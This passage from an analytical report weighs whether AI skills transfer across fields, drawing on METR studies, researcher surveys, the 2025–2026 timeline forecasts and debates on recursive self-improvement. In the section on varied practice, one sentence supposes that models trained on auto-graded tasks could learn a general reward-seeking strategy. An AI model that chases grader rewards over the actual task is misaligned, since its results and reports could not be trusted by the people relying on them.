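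METR saw no clear acceleration in optimization, which covers improvements such as stronger chess programs, better file compression and faster training of small AI models. One of its seven records, the matrix multiplication exponent, has since fallen sharply. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's AI-generated proof then lowered it to exactly 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as the previous six combined, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). But the proof is about very large grids, so it is more like the other mathematical results than like a faster chess program.

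METR suggests four reasons why fields might differ. People may be spending far more on finding vulnerabilities than on other searches. Models may be better at some kinds of discovery, perhaps because developers train them more heavily on those tasks. AI companies may be keeping their algorithmic improvements secret. Finally, incomplete records may hide an acceleration in some fields.

Another natural explanation is that some fields have results that are easy to check, but this can't be the whole explanation. A program's speed is easy to check, yet optimization showed no clear change. Easy checking may be necessary for a rapid acceleration, but it isn't enough to cause one. METR mentions it only in passing, noting that fields where a single number measures progress tend to have results that are easy to check.

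The time needed to test an idea probably explains much of the difference between mathematics and medicine. The fish oil trial took 17 weeks to test one, so even if models proposed medical links as quickly as they now prove theorems, doctors would take far longer to confirm them.

### Proposals for a polymath AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the best use of a model's breadth may be to look for disagreements between fields. In *The promise of polymath LLMs*, he points out that someone who knows N fields can look for useful overlaps in N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs, which is more than any person could study, but copies of a model could. He would have models examine pairs of distant fields, look for conflicts in what they know about the two, replace the conflicting beliefs with more consistent ones, and repeat. He allows that models may not yet reason well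 enough to do this.

Under the proposal, models would look for connections systematically instead of waiting for a scientist to pose the right problem. As with Swanson's method, though, producing candidates is easier than checking them. Two fields may seem to conflict only because they use a word differently or make different simplifying assumptions, and a model would need a way to tell such cases from real contradictions.

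Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist who founded the research collaboration Polymathic AI, wants to train models on scientific data as well as papers. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) proposes one model that learns from telescopes, medical scanners, sensors and simulations, and a shared data bank to supply it. Ho argues that language models can't reason from first principles about physical phenomena. This claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score on the unpublished physics problems, but a model trained on raw measurements might still find patterns that nobody has described in words.

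Ho also proposes measuring transfer before building the full model. The test is the same as in the Python experiments, except that the pretrained model and the one trained from scratch get the same total amount of computing. In early tests, pretraining on simulations of biological fluids or oceans improved predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics. Those fields share much of the physics of fluids, so the results are weak evidence for transfer between more distant fields. Ho would repeat the measurement across many fields and compare the results with a map of which fields already cite each other. If training on either of two fields improves predictions in the other, but the two rarely cite each other, scientists may have missed a connection. This would be a version of Swanson's search that starts from data instead of article titles.

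Fields also tend to resist corrections from outside, an obstacle that better models would not remove. Hanson, who has spent a career applying the tools of some fields to others, says each field has an expert version and a simpler public one. Specialists in other fields know only the public version and reject arguments that depend on the expert one. Conferences on the overlap between two subjects usually invite prestigious people from each rather than people who study the overlap. A commenter on Hanson's essay expects academics to resist insights from outside their fields for as long as they can, whatever the models produce.

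An outsider's claim is harder to reject when it is easy to prove. Nobody can dismiss a working attack on software because of who found it, and a computer-checked proof is nearly as hard to ignore. A claim that economics contradicts sociology has no such test. The link between magnesium and migraine falls in between. Doctors overlooked direct evidence from a 1973 report for fifteen years, then took it up after Swanson, an outsider, described eleven ways the treatment might work. He guessed that the report had failed to attract interest because too little was known about how magnesium could affect migraine. If he was right, a model will need to explain the mechanism behind a link, as well as name the link, for researchers in another field to take it seriously.

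## Forecasts of when transfer will be reliable

Few forecasts mention transfer. Most forecasters give a date for some kind of general AI and assume either that abilities will spread from one field to another or that developers will train models on every field separately, so two forecasters can agree on the date but disagree about transfer. The closest thing to a direct forecast comes from surveys of AI researchers, which included a few tasks that a system would have to learn from very little practice.

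### Playing an unfamiliar game

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. One task in all three surveys was for an AI system to play a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a difficult one, about as well as a human beginner, after playing it for less than ten minutes. The system could train on other games beforehand, so its success depends on how much it can carry over from them.

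The table gives the years by which respondents thought this task and three related ones had a 50 percent chance of being feasible. It has two columns for 2016 because two sources combined the answers differently. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50 percent. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, used the median answer.

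| Task | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play an unseen game as well as a beginner after 10 minutes | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Beat beginners at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | 2024.5 | 2032 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2031 | 2026 | 2027 |

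*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists six tasks that respondents to a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers expected to take more than ten years. The list includes the virtual world task, at 12 years, but not the unseen game, which respondents therefore expected by 2033 at the latest.

These dates are less informative than they seem. The median researcher thought the unseen game was ten years away in 2016, and still thought so in 2022. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years to express how hard a problem sounds, and give the same number whenever they are asked. The typical date across all tasks moved three years later between the two surveys, while the game's moved six, so the game is one of the clearer cases of this pattern.

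Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives the example of an AI system writing a hit song. Researchers asked when this would have a 50 percent chance of happening said in ten years, but those asked for the probability of it happening within ten years said 27.5 percent. Answers about the unseen game showed the same pattern, which probably explains why averaging both kinds of answer gives 2028 and the median gives 2026.

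Alexander counted the task as not done in 2023, but AI systems have since done part of it. SIMA 2 has completed tasks in commercial games it never trained on, though not quite at a beginner's level, and GPT-6 Astra has needed fewer actions than most people in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The ARC-AGI-3 games are small grid games made for testing, not a random sample of the games people play. But under the survey's definition, a task is feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, so this one may already be feasible.

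### How good the surveys have been

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 and found that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. This is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. Multiplying the forecast time to every task by 1.5, or dividing it by a similar factor, would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates among the tasks would have worsened it to 0.31. The researchers evidently had some idea which tasks would come first, although progress was faster than they expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

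The 2022 survey's forecasts were inaccurate. ChatGPT appeared three months later and achieved five tasks that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

The largest error was in mathematics. In October 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help within 27 years. OpenAI published its work on the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. The researchers had expected the unseen game to come at least 17 years before such a proof. They judged which tasks were easy by what people find easy, which is a poor guide when a model's abilities depend on what its developers could train it to do.

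The surveys also asked about human-level AI. In 2023 the researchers surveyed gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for every *occupation* was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues could not fully explain the gap in the journal version of the paper, published in 2025. Both definitions cover only what machines can do, not how they learned it, so a collection of systems trained separately for each job would satisfy them without any transfer.

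### The sceptics of 2025

Three researchers argued in 2025, each in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that poor generalization was holding AI back. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said on 26 September that nothing in current training methods makes a network generalize well. He said that training makes the network solve the problems in front of it, and that when abilities do carry over, it is usually because researchers found a suitable design by trial and error. He also argued that finding the only solution that fits the training problems isn't generalization.

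Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on 17 October that general AI was about a decade away. While writing a small language model program from scratch, he found that coding models kept returning to the usual approach and misunderstood anything unusual. He thinks they memorize too much, and that a model with less knowledge might have to rely more on general methods.

Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, said on 25 November that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best. He said a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably do better in later life. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. This forecast comes closer than most to giving a date for reliable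 transfer because it concerns learning efficiency.

Chollet had long made a similar criticism, but in 2025 he shortened his estimate for general AI from about ten years to about five. He did so because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them, as they did on the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead of only applying what they had memorized. Karpathy's and Chollet's dates and much of Sutskever's range fall before 2036, so even these critics did not rule out success within a decade, though they thought it would take new ideas about learning.

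Some of their evidence looks weaker now. A model produced the new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which it would not have done if it could only repeat familiar patterns. The claim that models need far more practice than people is harder to dismiss, because today's models get better results than earlier models but have also had much more training.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied to Sutton's view in February 2026. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei finds the difference between models and people puzzling but thinks it probably doesn't matter. A model starts training as more of a blank slate than a baby, so part of pretraining may correspond to evolution. He places in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. His account is a reasonable explanation of why pretraining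 takes so much data, but it doesn't explain why a pretrained model should still need thousands of practice problems in a new field, which was the point of Sutskever's example.

### The forecasts of 2026

The shorter forecasts of 2026 define general AI differently. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His definition is the most demanding for transfer because the Einstein test, which he also proposed, would require a system to find distant connections on its own. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, and Digg reported his forecast in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Most people never connect two distant fields, so a system could meet Legg's standard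 without doing so.

Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will be as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Patel that AI much better than people at almost everything might be only a year away, thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later date for full automation in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

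| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What it needs from transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February | 90% chance within ten years of AI equal to a "country of geniuses" | Training on checkable tasks has to improve some uncheckable ones |
| Hassabis | October | General AI in two to three years | Distant connections without a hint, if it must pass the Einstein test |
| Legg | November | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Little, if training covers enough kinds of work |
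| Patel | November | Expert level in every field by 2030 | Little between fields, if AI can speed up training in each |
| Christiano | November | A reasonable chance within a year of AI that far surpasses people at almost everything | Little at first, if AI research can supply what is missing |
| Erdil | November | Full automation, with a median date of 2040 | Enough to cover jobs with little training data, or separate training for each |

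None of these forecasts includes a success rate for applying an idea from one field to another, so each could come true without settling whether transfer is reliable. Hassabis comes closest by proposing a test.

The forecasts from November are also less independent than they look. METR had just published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all giving shorter timelines around that time, and complains that many people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Patel's views have changed a great deal. In 2025 Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60 percent chance of general AI by 2040. Opinion across the field has also moved back and forth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes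 doubt during 2025, then a sudden move to very short forecasts in early 2026.

Forecasters with a public record deserve somewhat more weight. Before 2025, respondents to a survey by the AI Futures Project and its partners gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents were about right on 2025 benchmark scores. But they were people interested enough to volunteer, and predicting scores a year ahead is much easier than predicting general AI.

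Expert panels have recently underestimated AI progress. One panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, although later scores could be lower because the problems change over time.

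Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record, used a definition that would test transfer better than most. An AI system has to pass as human to judges who try their best to expose it, and it competes with a human who is in the top 5 percent and can consult experts. A judge could therefore ask questions that require knowledge of two fields at once. But the group made its forecast in January 2023, before GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to what is likely now.

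### Scores that rise together

People who give short timelines often point out that models have improved in many fields at once, and statistical studies confirm this. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that a single number for each model accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on standard tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many benchmarks into one scale because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others.

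A common trend like this would appear even if nothing transferred. Suppose a company trains one network only on mathematics and another only on law, and doubles the computing power and data for both every year. Their scores will rise together and correlate strongly, even though neither network has learned anything from the other's field. Real laboratories use one network and improve its training in many fields with each release. Some of the correlation may come from transfer, but the scores alone can't show how much.

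A better test would compare two models that differ only in how much they trained on one field, and check whether their scores in other fields differ. The RLVR experiments did this with small models, and there were large gains in some subjects and almost none in others.

High scores in one field have also misled people about ability in other fields. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI system that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson replied that winning gold would be just another benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson* (June 2026), Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right.

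### Longer tasks in different fields

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. METR tests a model on many tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50 percent. If β is 1 and h is four hours, the model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

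Extending this trend is a common way to forecast general AI. Eli's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists it as the basis of one of the two models that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The trend comes mostly from software tasks, so using it to predict general AI assumes that AI will improve similarly at other kinds of work.

METR examined this assumption in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). In programming, competition mathematics and science questions, time horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving cars improved much more slowly.

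A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings. If horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use trails programming by about two years. That delay hardly matters to a forecast for 2036, as long as computer use keeps improving at the same pace.

Developers were building practice tasks for both programming and computer use, and both benefited from larger models, so the similar pace doesn't show that progress in programming caused progress in computer use. If transfer were strong, the less practised field might be expected to catch up as models improved, and a constant ratio is no evidence of that. Some fields, such as driving, don't keep pace at all, though driving systems are very different from language models.

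Even experts who accept the trend seem unsure how to extrapolate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a panel's median forecasts, made in 2026, for the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80 percent success. The experts expected the length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, but not to reach eight hours until 2030. It would therefore more than double within the year, then take up to four years to do so again. The superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so even the 2028 forecast looks late.

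### Whether varied practice will generalize

Amodei bases his optimism mainly on a comparison between reinforcement learning and the early history of pretraining. The first GPT model was trained on a narrow collection of novels and needed further training for each new task. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could attempt translation or summaries without being trained for them. Reinforcement learning began with equally narrow material, such as competition mathematics and code, and Amodei expects that as companies add more kinds of tasks, it will generalize in the same way.

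Web text was already varied before anyone trained on it, whereas developers have to build reinforcement learning tasks one type at a time. Unlike most real work, those tasks all have a clear end and an automatic grader, so the general strategy a model learns from them could be reward-seeking. Another reason for caution is that the small transformers in the experiment on hidden lists of numbers generalized only after training on most of the range of possible tasks.

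In the February interview, Patel raised the related objection that if Amodei is uncertain mainly about tasks that are hard to check, the models must not be general. According to thezvi, Amodei answered that models already generalize plenty from checkable tasks to others, and that even if they didn't, AI would still master everything checkable. thezvi mostly agrees, but thinks models usually perform less well outside the kind of task they trained on.

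The disagreement is therefore about how much ability models lose when they move to a new kind of work. The experiments with RLVR on mathematics suggest that the loss varies greatly between fields. The comparison with pretraining gives a good reason to expect the loss to shrink, but not to disappear by a particular year.

### Whether developers need transfer at all

Amodei also replies that poor transfer hardly matters if developers can train a model on nearly every kind of work. This may be the most important argument for forecasts. For example, a company could collect X-rays and train a model on them, so the model wouldn't need to get a radiologist's skills from mathematics. Kilov's observation that human experts transfer their skills poorly supports this argument, since an economy full of narrow specialists works well enough.

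Developers' behaviour suggests that they partly agree, since they would have less reason to pay for so many practice environments if training on a few fields were enough. Patel asked Amodei why companies build these environments if models will soon be able to learn a new job as people do. thezvi answers that building them clearly works, whereas learning on the job doesn't yet.

Programs can also check more tasks than it first appears. A program can check that the sums in a plan for a new business are right, that the sources it cites exist, and that the product's software runs, even though nobody can quickly check whether the plan is good. thezvi argues that training on such parts and on combinations of them covers much of the whole task. Amodei thinks a company could automate software engineering without any generalization beyond checkable tasks, but he accepts that nobody can check an entire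 company automatically.

Training on a wide range of fields is a convincing replacement for two of the three kinds of transfer. A model that has already trained on a field doesn't need transfer to reduce the data required to learn it, or to carry skills over from other tasks to ones it has practised directly. This training still wouldn't cover work with too little material to train on, such as a method used inside one firm or a science that is only a year old.

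Wide training is a weak substitute for the ability to make connections unprompted. It can cover a thousand specialities one by one, but most of the useful links between them haven't been discovered yet, so developers can't include them in the training data. Developers can instead train a model to search for links and reward it when one works. This is practical in mathematics, but in medicine each reward might require a clinical trial. If general AI arrives through wide training, it could have expert knowledge of every field but find connections readily in mathematics and only occasionally elsewhere.

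### Whether AI could find better ways to learn

The shortest forecasts assume that AI will solve the remaining problems itself. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that Patel, in an essay posted on 13 November, said AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. If he is right, AI systems might invent a training method that needs far less data, and Sutskever's objection would then no longer apply.

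Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, in that both have many results within reach that nobody has had the patience to pursue, and that AI went very quickly from getting addition wrong to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. METR's assessment offers some support. It attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps about 80 percent, to AI. METR presents that figure as a guess, and it depends on Anthropic's private data and the company's own measure of capability.

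Several writers cited by Noahpinion expect that diminishing returns will prevent runaway acceleration. Ramez Naam points out that, in OpenAI's data, AI could automate only short parts of the research process, and that faster progress needs rapidly growing amounts of computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

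The disagreement is about how fast AI's contribution to research grows and how fast the amount of research needed for further progress grows. Suppose that each time AI becomes twice as capable, it can do twice as much useful research. If each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, the doublings arrive sooner and sooner. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows unless people add researchers or computing power. Garicano and Imas's result makes the slower case more likely, but METR's estimate suggests that AI's contribution is growing quickly for now.

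Some research on transfer would be easy to automate. An AI agent can pretrain a small network on English, measure how much Python code it then needs to learn the language, change the training method and try again, all without human judgement. Thousands of such experiments might well find methods that reduce the data needed, although a method that helps a small network can fail in a large one.

Researchers can't test unprompted connections as quickly. To know whether a new training method makes a model better at noticing useful connections, they need problems whose connections are real, verifiable and absent from the training data. Mathematics can supply many such problems. For biology or economics, someone would first have to collect them, and every success researchers publish could contaminate later tests.
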